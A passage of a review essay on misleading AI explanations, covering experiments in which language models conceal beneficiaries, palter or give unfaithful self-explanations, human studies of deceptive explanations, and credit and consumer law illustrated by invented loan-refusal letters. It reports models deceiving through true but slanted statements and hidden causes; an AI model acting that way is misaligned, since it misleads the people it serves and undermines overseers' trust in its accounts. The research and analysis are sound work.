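Dogra and colleagues count a wrong guess by the critic as a successful deception, but the lobbyist may not have fooled the critic. The other companies on the list were also relevant to the bill, and "regenerative medicines" might help one of them more than it helps Happyheart. A critic that named that company would be right about who benefits most. The critics were also language models, and the researchers didn't test whether people would be fooled.

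Because the lobbyist had instructions to conceal the company, the experiment measures models' ability to conceal it rather than their tendency to do so. When the researchers removed these instructions from the prompt for a medium-sized model, the critic's success rate on a smaller sample rose from 62% to 78%.

### What each design counts as misleading

The three designs would treat explanation C differently, mainly because they compare the text with different things.

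| Study | What it counts as misleading | What it compares the text with | How it would treat explanation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giannouris and colleagues | True facts arranged or worded to suit a goal | The same model's summary without the goal | Catches it, unless the model also omits the postcode without a goal |
| Liang and colleagues | True statements that omit key context | A judge's idea of what matters | Catches it if the judge knows about the postcode |
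| Dogra and colleagues | Wording that hides who benefits | The company the researchers chose | Catches it if a critic names the missed payment as the decisive factor |

The idea in the row for the amendments carries over well to C, but it needs some adaptation because C hides a cause rather than a beneficiary. A critic would read C and have to name the factor that decided the application, and anyone with the scoring model could mark the answer right or wrong. This avoids both the search for a neutral text and the argument about what counts as key context.

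These differences also mean that the figures can't be combined into a rate at which models mislead people. A 57.8% rise in paltering according to o3-mini and a wording shift of 0.202 according to Qwen3 8B measure different things. Together, the studies support a more limited conclusion, that models can slant true material and do so more when they have a goal or are rewarded for pleasing people.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns advice and subject explanations about insurance plans, vacuum cleaners and bills, not explanations of how a system reached its output. The JANUS method could be extended to some system explanations fairly easily. A researcher could give a chatbot the full breakdown of the applicant's score and have it write two letters, one with no goal and one for a lender that wants fewer complaints. If the second letter dropped the postcode or called it a location adjustment,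 the lender's goal would be the likely cause.

Self-explanations are harder to test this way, because researchers usually can't give the model a list of true facts about its own reasoning. One option is to use the models that Plunkett and colleagues trained to choose flats, since the team had estimates of what drove each model's choices. Researchers could then ask one of these models to explain a choice, first neutrally and then with the goal of making the choice look sensible, and check whether the features that mattered most are moved to the end of the second explanation or missing from it.

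## What readers come to believe: experiments with people

Explanation C could lead the applicant to believe what it suggests, trust the lender's model more, handle her next application badly, or misjudge what the model will do. Experiments with readers usually measure one of these outcomes: belief, trust, task performance, or understanding of the system. A good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. Explanation B, for example, might leave her trusting the lender while she spends a year working towards a raise that won't help.

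### Predicting a system from its explanations

Researchers often measure understanding with forward simulation, in which people predict a system's output from the explanations they are given. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people such a test and varied how well the explanations matched the system.

Participants saw jagged lines and predicted whether an AI would label each one Class A or Class B. Somewhere in each line, the researchers had added a peak (Class A) or a dip (Class B) that took up 15% of the line's length. The rest of the line wandered at random and had peaks and dips of similar size, so the added one was hard to spot. A coloured highlight showed which part of the line the AI had supposedly used, but not what to look for there. Participants had to work that out from 20 practice lines, learning the AI's answer after each one.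 They then predicted its answers for 20 more lines without feedback.

Baer and colleagues labelled the lines by their own rule instead of using a real AI, so they knew exactly where a correct highlight belonged. One group saw the highlight in the right place, while the other three saw it shifted sideways so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the added peak or dip.

| Overlap with the correct place | Average share of correct predictions | People who described the right rule |
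|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower when the highlights were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct. When they were 85% correct, the estimated drop was 6.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval running from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The researchers had set 10 points, or two extra mistakes in 20, as the size of drop that would matter, and here they could neither detect a drop nor rule out one that large. They could rule out a 10-point drop between 70% and 55%.

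Baer and colleagues think this pattern suggests a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make no difference. A simpler explanation may be that people who scored 54.4% were already close to guessing, so their scores could not fall much further. The two earlier drops, of 6.6 and 8.1 points, were about the same size, which also fits a steady decline that stops at chance.

The averages also hide a split between participants. With fully correct highlights, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. Worse explanations therefore mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict well.

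This is evidence against requiring every reader to form a correct mental model, because even the fully correct highlights, which were exactly faithful to the rule, would fail that test. It would be fairer to count how many more applicants misunderstand C than D and hold the lender responsible for the difference.

### Good predictions from the wrong rule

Baer and colleagues also asked participants to describe the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 23 people who predicted best with fully correct highlights, 12 described the peaks and dips, 9 described something else and 2 reported no pattern. In the 85% group, only 8 of the 17 people who described the right rule got at least 16 predictions right.

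Part of this gap may arise because an abstract shape is hard to put into words. Baer and colleagues also suggest that some people learned to use the explanation without learning how the AI made its decisions. In the loan example, someone who reads many of the lender's letters might notice that it refuses every applicant whose letter mentions a "location adjustment". She could predict refusals from the letters very well and still think the adjustment is about flood risk.

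A test that relied only on prediction would count her as having understood the model. That may be good enough if she only wants to know who will be refused, but not if she wants to argue that the adjustment is unfair. A test that relied only on descriptions would fail people who understand more than they can say. Evaluators can reduce both problems by asking for predictions about cases where the right theory and the wrong one people are likely to hold lead to different answers. Here, they would ask about an applicant whose postcode carries the deduction but has no risk of flooding.

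People's sense of having understood was a poor guide to how accurate their predictions were. Among those who saw fully correct highlights, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When the highlights were 70% correct, 40% still agreed, and when they were 55% correct, 37% did, although predictions in both groups were barely better than guesses. The ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the highlights were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), but mostly had almost no correlation otherwise. A lender that asked applicants whether they understood its letter would therefore learn least from their answers when the letter was bad.

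Studies of real explanation methods have also found a weak connection between faithfulness and understanding. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Colin and colleagues in which people learned from heatmaps on images and then predicted the AI's output. Heatmaps that scored higher for correctness didn't clearly help people more, and for some sets of images they were associated with worse predictions. The heatmaps came from different methods and may also have differed in complexity, which could explain the result.

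Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the position of the highlight, but their experiment is much simpler than most real cases. The rule concerned a single feature, and the supposed AI never made a mistake. Every group also saw some kind of highlight, so the results can't show whether a misplaced highlight is worse than none.

### A wrong verdict with reasons attached

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) measured belief by asking 589 people in the US to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw feedback from an AI system and could change their answer. About half of the participants saw only a verdict, "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE". The others also saw reasons for the verdict, written by OpenAI's language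 model GPT-3. Around half of the feedback was wrong.

These were subject explanations, which explained the headlines rather than the AI. For example, one false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation stated that the headline was true and that the organisation was launching a national bus tour.

A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased both effects by a little under half, raising belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowering belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

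Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that deceptive explanations, like fake news, may benefit from novelty and emotional content. But they did not preregister this comparison, and part of the difference could come from people's initial ratings. Someone who initially rates a true headline 4 can move only one point towards the truth, but three points away from it.

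An earlier version, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), also includes people who rated trivia statements, for a total of 1,192 participants. The answer key for the trivia may contain a mistake. A table of examples lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. If this is more than a misprint, the experiment counted some people as deceived when they had learned something true. The headline results come from different participants, so this doesn't affect them.

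Deceptive explanations were less effective when they were logically invalid, meaning that their reasons could be true and their verdict still false. One such explanation supported a headline about Newsmax's plans to expand by noting that the network backed Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager, but neither fact would show that it planned to expand. People believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was invalid, by an estimated 0.35 points, but the researchers found no significant effect for true headlines.

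A valid argument from true statements can't have a false conclusion, so an explanation that misleads using only true statements, as C does, must lead the reader to make a bad inference. The result for false headlines suggests that people sometimes notice a bad inference when an explanation spells it out. C leaves the inference to the applicant, so she may be less likely to question it.

The effects may differ today. GPT-3 is several generations old, and the researchers filtered its explanations for quality before using them. An assistant that is wrong half the time is also unusual, and people who use a more reliable one may become more willing to believe it, even when it is wrong.

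### Right advice for the wrong reason

A false explanation can do harm even when the advice that comes with it is correct. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 160 people who had to identify the architectural styles of buildings. It compared no support, AI advice alone, advice with correct explanations, and advice with incorrect explanations. Participants then had to do the task without the AI.

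Incorrect explanations lowered people's performance while they worked with the AI. After the researchers took the AI away, people were worse at identifying architectural styles on their own, and their accounts of how to do it contained flawed reasoning. In an invented example, an AI might correctly call a church Gothic but say that Gothic buildings have round arches. A student who accepts this explanation gets that church right but may misidentify the next Gothic church because its arches are pointed.

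B could harm the loan applicant after a similar delay, because the damage would appear only when she reapplied with a higher income. An experiment that ended when she finished reading the letter would not detect it.

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a similar problem with bird photographs. Its 136 participants first identified each bird alone, then saw the AI's advice with an explanation and could change their answer. Some people saw explanations in words and others saw pictures of similar birds. Each participant received both correct and incorrect explanations, and the researchers also varied how assertive the explanations sounded.

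According to Baer and colleagues' review, the incorrect explanations made people less accurate, particularly non-experts. Beginners had little to rely on besides the photograph and the AI, while experts could also use their knowledge of plumage, habitat and migration.

Morrison and colleagues connect their work to faithfulness, but participants could catch a bad explanation without knowing anything about the AI. If the text described a red beak and the bird's beak was yellow, they could see the mistake in the photograph. These errors are therefore more like failures of factuality than failures of faithfulness. The same is true of the architecture experiment, where someone could have identified the false reasons by checking a book on architecture.

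Nourani and colleagues came closer to B. They tested a system that recognises activities in videos and varied how truthfully its explanations reflected its reasoning. People who saw less truthful explanations did worse at reviewing the videos than people who saw accurate ones or none at all. The comparison with no explanation, which the experiment with the jagged lines lacked, shows that an unfaithful explanation can be worse than none.

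The less truthful explanations also made people agree with the system less often. A person who sees a strange explanation may reject the system's answer even when it is correct, whereas in Danry and colleagues' experiment explanations made people follow wrong verdicts.

Accurate explanations don't always improve decisions. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) compared decisions people made without AI, with an AI's prediction, and with both a prediction and an explanation. Predictions tended to make people more accurate, but there was no conclusive evidence that explanations improved accuracy further. People had some ability to tell when the AI was wrong, and explanations didn't significantly change it.

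### Trust can go up or down

Experiments on trust are even harder to reconcile. The law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment trusted an unfair bail model more after seeing explanations that hid its unfairness. Papenmeier and colleagues tested people who used an AI to decide whether tweets were fit to publish. According to Nourani and colleagues' summary of the results, explanations that misrepresented the AI could reduce trust, although the AI's accuracy was also important.

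Both results can be right, because some unfaithful explanations are plausible, while others look like nonsense and make people wary. Baer and colleagues report the same split in the wider literature, where some incorrect explanations raise trust and some nonsensical ones lower it.

People can also misplace their trust when the explanation is accurate, because the system may be wrong. In their overview of earlier work, Spitzer and colleagues distinguish incorrect advice from incorrect explanations, and list a 2024 study by Sadeghi and colleagues among those that combined incorrect advice with correct explanations. If people trust a system more in that situation, an unfaithful explanation can't be the reason. They are like the loan officer who let a wrong refusal stand because the reason for it made sense.

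In the headline experiment, people who reported more general trust in AI changed their beliefs more when they saw a wrong verdict without reasons. The researchers found no sign that trust increased the extra effect of adding reasons. A general warning to trust AI less might therefore protect people from bare verdicts, but the experiment offers little evidence that it would protect them from a persuasive explanation.

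Newer experiments with language models often measure whether people like an explanation. In *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2026) showed 759 people film recommendations with explanations either generic or adapted to the context, and interviewed 30 people afterwards. The adapted explanations made people more interested in watching the films, especially those who already trusted the system. References to films they had seen could help, although too much detail felt redundant. These results are useful to a company that wants people to enjoy its service, but they don't show whether the explanations were true.

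### Why the results conflict

Some experiments have found that explanations reduce overreliance, which means accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues report such a result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. According to Spitzer and colleagues, the paper argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against the benefit, so an explanation helps when it makes checking easier.

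D lets the applicant check the subtraction easily by doing it herself, but she can't check that the lender's figures are real. D therefore protects her from a bad inference but not from a lender that lies about its model.

Studies may disagree largely because some explanations are easier to check than others. An expert can check a bad explanation of a bird against the photograph and her own knowledge, but Baer and colleagues designed their jagged-line task so that participants had no such knowledge. Refused loan applicants similarly lack the knowledge to check an explanation of the scoring model's decision. Experiments in which people can see the answer for themselves will therefore tend to underestimate how much an unfaithful refusal letter could mislead an applicant.

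People also have to read an explanation before its content can help or harm them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports two studies in which participants often spent very little time on explanations, especially when the AI agreed with them. The more time people had spent making up their own minds, the less likely they were to switch to the AI's answer. If most participants in an experiment barely read the explanations, true and false ones may appear equally harmless. The finding about reading time may not apply to a refused applicant, who has a strong reason to read her letter closely.

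Designers can make people think harder. Danry and colleagues describe an experiment on healthy food choices in which limiting participants' access to the AI's recommendations made them rely more on their own reasoning. This reduced overreliance but was more tiring. Danry and colleagues had earlier found that turning an explanation into a question helped people spot flawed reasoning better than explanations did, even those from a system that was always right. A lender could use the same idea by asking the applicant what she thinks would have changed the decision before telling her what would have.

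The form of an explanation matters too, but *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes the research on explanation styles as largely conflicting. Van der Waa and colleagues found that example-based explanations could increase overreliance, while Chen and colleagues found that they improved the joint performance of people and AI, and that feature-based ones led to overreliance. Explanations in different styles often contain different information too, so comparing them can't easily show whether the style or the information mattered. Morrison and colleagues avoided directly comparing words with pictures for this reason.

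The findings on expertise also appear to conflict. Experts coped better with bad explanations of birds. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* found that people with experience of AI were more sceptical, while those without it were easily swayed by misleading suggestions, even when their first answer had been right. But in the headline experiment, people who said they knew more about a topic were more likely to believe false headlines that came with deceptive explanations.

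Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as a reason, but the order of the questions could be another. Participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a convincing explanation may itself have made them feel better informed. People who fell for it would then have reported more knowledge because of the explanation, not necessarily because of real expertise. Testing participants' knowledge before they saw the feedback would give better evidence.

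### How close the experiments come to explanation C

The experiments with the clearest designs mostly tested errors like those in A or B. The table shows what was wrong with the explanations in each experiment.

| Experiment | Outcome measured | Fault in the explanation | Closest letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baer and colleagues | Understanding | Pointed partly to the wrong place | B |
| Danry and colleagues | Belief | Argued for a false verdict | A |
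| Morrison and colleagues | Task performance | Did not fit the bird | A |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Task performance, with and without the AI | Gave wrong reasons for a correct answer | A |
| Nourani and colleagues | Task performance and agreement | Misrepresented the system's reasoning | B |

None of these experiments isolates an AI explanation that misleads even though every statement in it is true. The headline experiment may include similar cases. Danry and colleagues say they balanced true and false explanations in each condition, which suggests that some deceptive explanations gave true reasons for a wrong verdict. But those explanations opened by calling a true headline false or a false one true, so a fact-checker could have rejected them for that statement alone. The study's main results also combine these cases with explanations whose reasons were false.

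Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment resembles C in another way, because its explanations hid a factor people would have wanted to know about. It measured the law students' trust in the model, but not their beliefs about what would have changed a decision. JANUS's ratings came from people who had all the facts, rather than from readers who had only the summary.

An experiment on C would not be hard to run. Researchers could describe the refused applicant to a group of people and give each person one of five letters: B, C, D, a version of C that adds that paying on time would not have changed the decision, or a refusal with no reason. They would then ask each person whether she would have got the loan if she had paid on time, and what she should do before applying again. They could use the scoring model to check the first answer and to test whether the suggested plan would work.

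The letter with no reason is needed as a baseline because some people will assume that a missed payment matters whatever the lender writes. Suppose 50% of its readers think that paying on time would have got her the loan, compared with 70% of C's readers. The lender's sentence would then have misled about one reader in five. With about 93 people per letter, an experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Testing all five letters would take 465 people, fewer than Danry and colleagues recruited for the headlines alone.

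Researchers could run a similar experiment on a language model's self-explanations. In a hint test, they know which cause the explanation left out. They could choose explanations that contain only true statements but don't mention the professor's hint, show them to people, and ask what the model would have answered without the hint. They could then check people's predictions against the model's answers to the unhinted question.

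## What laws and developers' rules require

A lender that sent explanation B or C could already be breaking the law, depending on where the applicant lives. European consumer law has the clearest rule against misleading people with true statements, and American credit law has the clearest rule against giving the wrong reason. Anthropic and OpenAI have also written honesty rules for their own models, but these are company policies.

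### Misleading consumers with true statements

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, formally *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), requires member states to ban misleading commercial practices. Under Article 6, a practice is misleading if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation or anything else about it is likely to deceive the average consumer, "even if the information is factually correct". An authority can stop a misleading practice without proving that the business meant to deceive. The directive is still in force, and amendments that have applied since 27 September 2026, which mostly concern environmental claims, leave this test unchanged.

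Under Article 7, a business misleads consumers by omission if it leaves out, hides or unclearly words material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision. Courts have to allow for limits of space and time, so a text message can leave out more than a letter can, but the lender that wrote C had room for another sentence.

Both articles apply only if the practice is likely to make the consumer take a "transactional decision" that she would not otherwise have taken, and this includes deciding not to buy something. After reading C, the applicant may wait a year and reapply to the same lender instead of trying a competitor that ignores postcodes, which looks like such a decision.

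The lender would still have two defences. The first is that Article 6 covers deception only about listed matters, such as a product's price, its main characteristics or the consumer's rights, and the reason for a refusal isn't plainly one of them. Article 7 has no such list, so the missing postcode is the better ground for a complaint. The lender could also argue that a refusal letter doesn't promote, sell or supply anything and so isn't a commercial practice. A letter that invited her to apply again would weaken that argument, but it is uncertain how a court would rule.

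The directive fits the earlier example of the longer loan much better. If a lender's chatbot tells a customer that a five-year loan is easier to afford than a three-year one and leaves out the extra interest, it is promoting a product and misleading her about the price. The same answer from a chatbot whose owner has no stake in selling loans would probably fall outside the directive, although the customer would be just as wrong about the cost.

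### Giving the reasons a lender actually used

In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give applicants the specific reasons for a refusal, or to tell them they can ask for the reasons. A lender can't just write that the applicant's score was too low. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the regulation, the stated reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

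B breaks this rule because the lender's model doesn't score income. The lender can't defend itself by pointing out that her income really is low, or that the government's sample form lists insufficient income as a reason. If the real reason isn't on the form, the lender has to write it in. For example, a lender that considers references from banks but ignores those from finance companies has to write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would misdescribe what it looked at (example from CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, last checked for updates on 24 August 2026).

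C breaks another part of the interpretation, which requires a lender that uses a scoring system to disclose every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The postcode accounted for 45 of the 50 points she lost, so on any ordinary reading it was a principal reason.

However, the CFPB accepts two ways of choosing the "principal" reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. In an invented example, everyone starts at 620 points, 95% of applicants lose 45 for their postcode, and applicants lose 5 for each missed payment. The table uses these figures to compare our applicant with each group.

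| Compared with | Average lost for postcode | Her extra loss | Average lost for missed payments | Her extra loss | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People just above 600 | 0 | 45 | 15 | −10 | Postcode |
| All applicants | 42.75 | 2.25 | 1 | 4 | Missed payment |

Nobody who loses 45 points can reach 600, so the first comparison identifies the postcode. The second identifies the missed payment, because losing points for a postcode is normal among this lender's applicants. A lender using the second method could try to defend C by arguing that the missed payment set her apart most. The example is extreme, since this lender refuses at least 95% of applicants, but it shows that an approved method for choosing reasons may not identify the reason that decided the case.

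The CFPB doesn't require a lender that lists both factors to explain how or why they counted against her, so "postcode; missed payment" would be enough. She could read that and still think that paying on time would have got her the loan. Regulation B therefore forbids C but permits a letter that could leave her with the same mistaken belief.

### Explaining an automated decision in the EU

European applicants can ask for more than a list of factors. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union decided what this means in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), a dispute over a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator had refused a customer because an automated assessment by the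 credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated their credit as too poor.

The Court ruled that the customer could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the data. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, according to the full passage quoted by the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would satisfy the rule. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

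The words "actually applied" rule out B. C also falls short because it would lead the applicant to challenge the wrong thing. If the lender followed the Court's suggestion and tried changing each item of her data, it would have to tell her that a different postcode would have got her the loan and that paying on time would not, which is very close to explanation D. For A, the applicant can use a separate GDPR right to have the lender correct her payment record if it contains the error.

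Dun & Bradstreet had objected that it would have to reveal trade secrets. The Court answered that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. This also helps with checking B, because a judge who has the model's details can compare them with the letter.

The right applies only if she asks for the information, and it may not apply if the lender's staff properly review each application. The Court also didn't say which changes to the data a lender must report, so a lender could still pick an uninformative one.

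Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends the idea to decisions that a person makes with the help of an AI system. Anyone such a decision significantly harms can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. B would misstate those elements and C would leave one out. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the person this right. It covers the systems listed as high-risk in the Act's Annex III, and Leaseurope, a leasing trade body, confirms that these include credit scoring. A points table that staff wrote by hand might not count as an AI system, but one that a program learned from past loans probably would.

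On paper, this right to an explanation already applies. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). An amending law called the AI Omnibus had entered into force on 27 July. Its text, published by the Council of the European Union (2026), postpones the rules for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, but it doesn't postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter.

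But the postponed rules include the one that classifies a system as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no credit-scoring system has that status until December 2027 and that nobody can use Article 86 before then. The applicant could reply that the article refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists. The lender gets more help from another amended provision, which says that the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules begin only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems for public authorities, however, have to comply by August 2030. A private lender that makes no significant design changes to an old model may therefore never owe the applicant an explanation under Article 86. For now, she would do better to rely on the GDPR.

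The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026), which campaigned for Article 86, wants explanations under the article to let people challenge AI decisions effectively. The article doesn't state this requirement, but the Court already imposes it under the GDPR, so judges may well read Article 86 the same way.

### A duty to avoid careless speech

These rules all concern particular dealings, such as a sale or a decision about a person. Probably none of them applies if a chatbot gives a student a subtly wrong account of inflation. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) looked for a general duty to tell the truth in EU law and found only scattered duties, mostly limited to particular professions, sectors or public bodies. They propose a new legal duty for companies that provide language models.

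The duty Wachter and colleagues propose would be to minimise "careless speech", meaning output that sounds plausible, helpful and confident but contains factual inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. Such output counts as careless speech regardless of intention. They worry less about obvious fabrications than about small errors and oversimplifications, which even experts may accept and which could gradually degrade what a society knows. Drawing on Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, they regard a language model as an "incidental" truth teller, whose statements are often true because true statements were common in its training data.

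They don't think disclaimers solve the problem. They compared companies' descriptions of their chatbots with the accompanying warnings, and found that Microsoft promoted Bing as something like a research assistant while warning that its answers might sound convincing but be incomplete or wrong. People easily miss such warnings, and the advertising encourages them to trust the answers anyway.

According to a summary by the University of Oxford (2024), the duty would, among other things, require companies to be open about their training data, their models' limitations and how they fine-tune the models. They would also have to build fact checking and confidence scores into the output. Wachter and colleagues add that companies should draw on more varied and representative sources, and that the public should have a say, through open and democratic processes, in how companies align models with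 the truth.

They cite as precedent a German case in which the Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamation over what its search box suggested when people typed a name. Google hadn't written the suggestions by hand, much as a chatbot's owner doesn't write its answers. But the precedent is narrower than the proposed duty. Defamation has an identifiable victim who can complain, unlike an oversimplified account of inflation. The German court also expected Google to act only after it learned of the problem.

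The obvious objection is that somebody has to decide what is true. A government with that power could use it against its critics, and even an honest official body can be wrong or slow to change its mind. In 2012 the US Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals. Four justices compared a general power to punish falsehoods with the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Anyone can check a claim about a medal in a register. Claims about economics or nutrition are harder to check, so judges are likely to be even warier of a law against false ones.

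The proposed duty partly avoids making regulators decide what is true, because it covers how companies design their models rather than whether each sentence is true. A regulator could check that a company had built a fact-checking function without ruling on the causes of inflation. But a fact-checking function needs something to check against, so someone must still choose which authorities to use. Requiring companies to use several kinds of source and show where they disagree would make that choice less dangerous but wouldn't remove it. Evans and colleagues' narrow standard also depends on a choice of authorities.

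The objection is much weaker against rules about the loan letters. An official can find out that the applicant missed one payment, not three, or that the lender's model ignores income, without settling a scientific or political dispute. The four justices themselves accepted that governments can punish fraud.

The careless speech duty would clearly cover A, if a language model had written it. It might also cover C, as a misleading oversimplification. B is harder to cover, because fact checking and varied sources can't show what a lender's scoring model did. The duty is still a proposal, and the European Commission has since withdrawn the draft AI Liability Directive, one of the laws that Wachter and colleagues hoped might include it.

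### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, which describes at length the character and behaviour the company wants from them and is used in training. The constitution doesn't make honesty an absolute rule, but it comes close. Claude should almost never lie to or actively deceive anyone, including through white lies and false impressions intentionally created by selective framing or technically true statements. Under the 2025 editions of OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, by default a model should not mislead users, either by stating something it knows to be untrue or by deliberately withholding something that would materially change their understanding.

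| Subject | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | Almost never, white lies included | Not by default, but an explicit instruction can permit them |
| Selective emphasis | Allowed for the sake of kindness, but not to create a false impression | Not allowed as a way of steering users towards the model's own agenda |
| Misleading implication | Counts as deception if the model intends it | No separate rule, but the general default against misleading users applies |
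| Withheld information | Share what is relevant unless something outweighs it, such as a business's legitimate reasons | Do not deliberately withhold what would materially change the user's understanding, subject to confidentiality |
| The model's own reasoning | The reasoning it writes should reflect what really drives its behaviour | Share relevant details of its reasoning, though users usually don't see the raw chain of thought |

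The two companies would treat the lender's chatbot differently. Suppose the lender builds it on Claude, gives it the full breakdown of the score and tells it not to mention postcodes. Under the constitution, Claude could accept that the lender has a business reason for secrecy and decline to tell the applicant what decided her case, but it could not write C so that she would blame the missed payment.

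By default, OpenAI's rule on withholding seems stricter, because the postcode would certainly change the applicant's understanding. Users and the businesses building on the model can override that default with explicit instructions. The Spec's usual example is a model playing a human character, which is harmless. A lender might try to use an override for C, but the Spec also bars businesses from instructing a model to break the law. In the United States, C as it stands would normally breach Regulation B. Where no such law applies, OpenAI's rules give the applicant less protection than Anthropic's.

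Neither rule helps if the lender doesn't tell the chatbot about the postcode. A model that knows only about the missed payment and writes C hasn't deliberately withheld anything. The lender has, but the two documents are about how the models behave.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules also differ on self-explanations. Anthropic asks that the reasoning Claude writes before an answer match the reasoning behind its behaviour, which comes close to requiring faithfulness. A model can do this only as far as it has access to its own workings, and Claude 3.5 Haiku may have lacked that access when it said it had done an addition by carrying the one. OpenAI asks its models for relevant details, which doesn't address this problem. Its models may also show users only a summary of their reasoning, in which case users can't check the answer against the original reasoning.

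These provisions record what the companies want, which their training can fail to achieve. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 still slanted its wording when Giannouris and colleagues gave it an institution's goal, although the Model Spec already had a default rule against misleading and nothing in the prompt overrode it. The slant was small, however, and slanted wording doesn't always mislead the reader. Anthropic's hint test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet predates the 2026 constitution, so it can't show whether the constitution has made a difference. A fair test would be to give Claude the lender's score breakdown and request for secrecy, then check whether it declines to explain or writes C.

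### Who has to be misled

A court applying the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive asks how the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful, would understand the letter, not whether this applicant misread it. Judges must decide this using their own judgement and don't need a survey, so an experiment in which C misled one reader in five would be useful evidence but wouldn't decide the case. If a practice is aimed at a particular group, the court considers how an average member of that group would understand it. In a 2024 case about an Italian lender that offered insurance alongside its loans, the Court of Justice accepted that even an average consumer's decisions can suffer from cognitive biases, but it didn't treat the framing of the offer as unfair in itself.

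Under the GDPR and Article 86, the explanation has to be useful to the person affected by the decision. Under Article 86, her own view that the decision harmed her also helps to establish her right to an explanation. If she once worked for the lender and saw through C, she would still be entitled to a proper account of her case, and the average consumer would still be misled. Compliance with Regulation B depends little on what the reader understands. An examiner can find a breach by comparing the letter with the scoring system, without asking what anyone believed. The CFPB assumes that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, but it doesn't test how she understands the reasons she gets.

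The developers' rules depend largely on what the model intends, and that is the hardest of these things to establish.

| Rule | Whose understanding or intention matters | A: false fact | B: wrong cause | C: misleading omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | The average consumer | Forbidden if it affects a decision | Forbidden if it affects a decision | Forbidden if it affects a decision |
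| Regulation B | Nobody's: the letter must match the scoring | Probably forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden if the postcode is a principal reason |
| GDPR, after the 2025 judgment | The affected person | Inadequate | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person | Inadequate, once the right applies | Inadequate, once the right applies | Inadequate, once the right applies |
| Careless speech proposal | Society as a whole | Covered | Unclear | Possibly covered |
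| Anthropic's constitution | The model | Forbidden if the model knows it is false | Forbidden if the model knows it is false | Forbidden if the model means to mislead |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | The model | As above, unless instructed otherwise | As above, unless instructed otherwise | Forbidden if deliberate, unless instructed otherwise |

The first row also assumes that a court would treat a refusal letter as a commercial practice.

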